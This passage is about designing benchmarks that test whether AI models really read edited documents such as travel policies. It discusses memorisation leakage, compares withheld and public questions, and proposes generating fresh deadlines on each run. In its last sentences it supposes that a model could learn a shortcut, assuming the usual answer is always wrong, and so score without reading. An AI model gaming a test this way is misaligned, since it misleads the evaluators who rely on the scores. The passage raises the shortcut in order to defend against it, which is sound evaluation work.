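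Leakage is a particular problem for tests that use edited documents. If a model has seen a test policy with its 17-day deadline often enough during training, it will default to 17 for that policy. It can then answer correctly without reading the document, and the correct answer will be counted as an improvement in reading.

Han and colleagues withheld 67 of their 1,116 questions because those questions contain unpublished data. Gemini 4 Argon answered 63 per cent of the withheld questions correctly and 54 per cent of the public ones, so there is no sign that publication helped it. That is unsurprising for a new benchmark, and the comparison will be more useful in a year or two.

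HalluLens generates new questions for each evaluation. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results harder to reproduce, so they require scores to stay stable from one version to the next. For travel policies, a program can draw a new deadline for every document each time it runs the test, which makes a memorised answer useless. It should keep the usual 30 days in some documents, much as *CounterCount* pairs each edited image with an ordinary one. Otherwise a model could learn that the usual answer is always wrong on this test and avoid it without reading the document.
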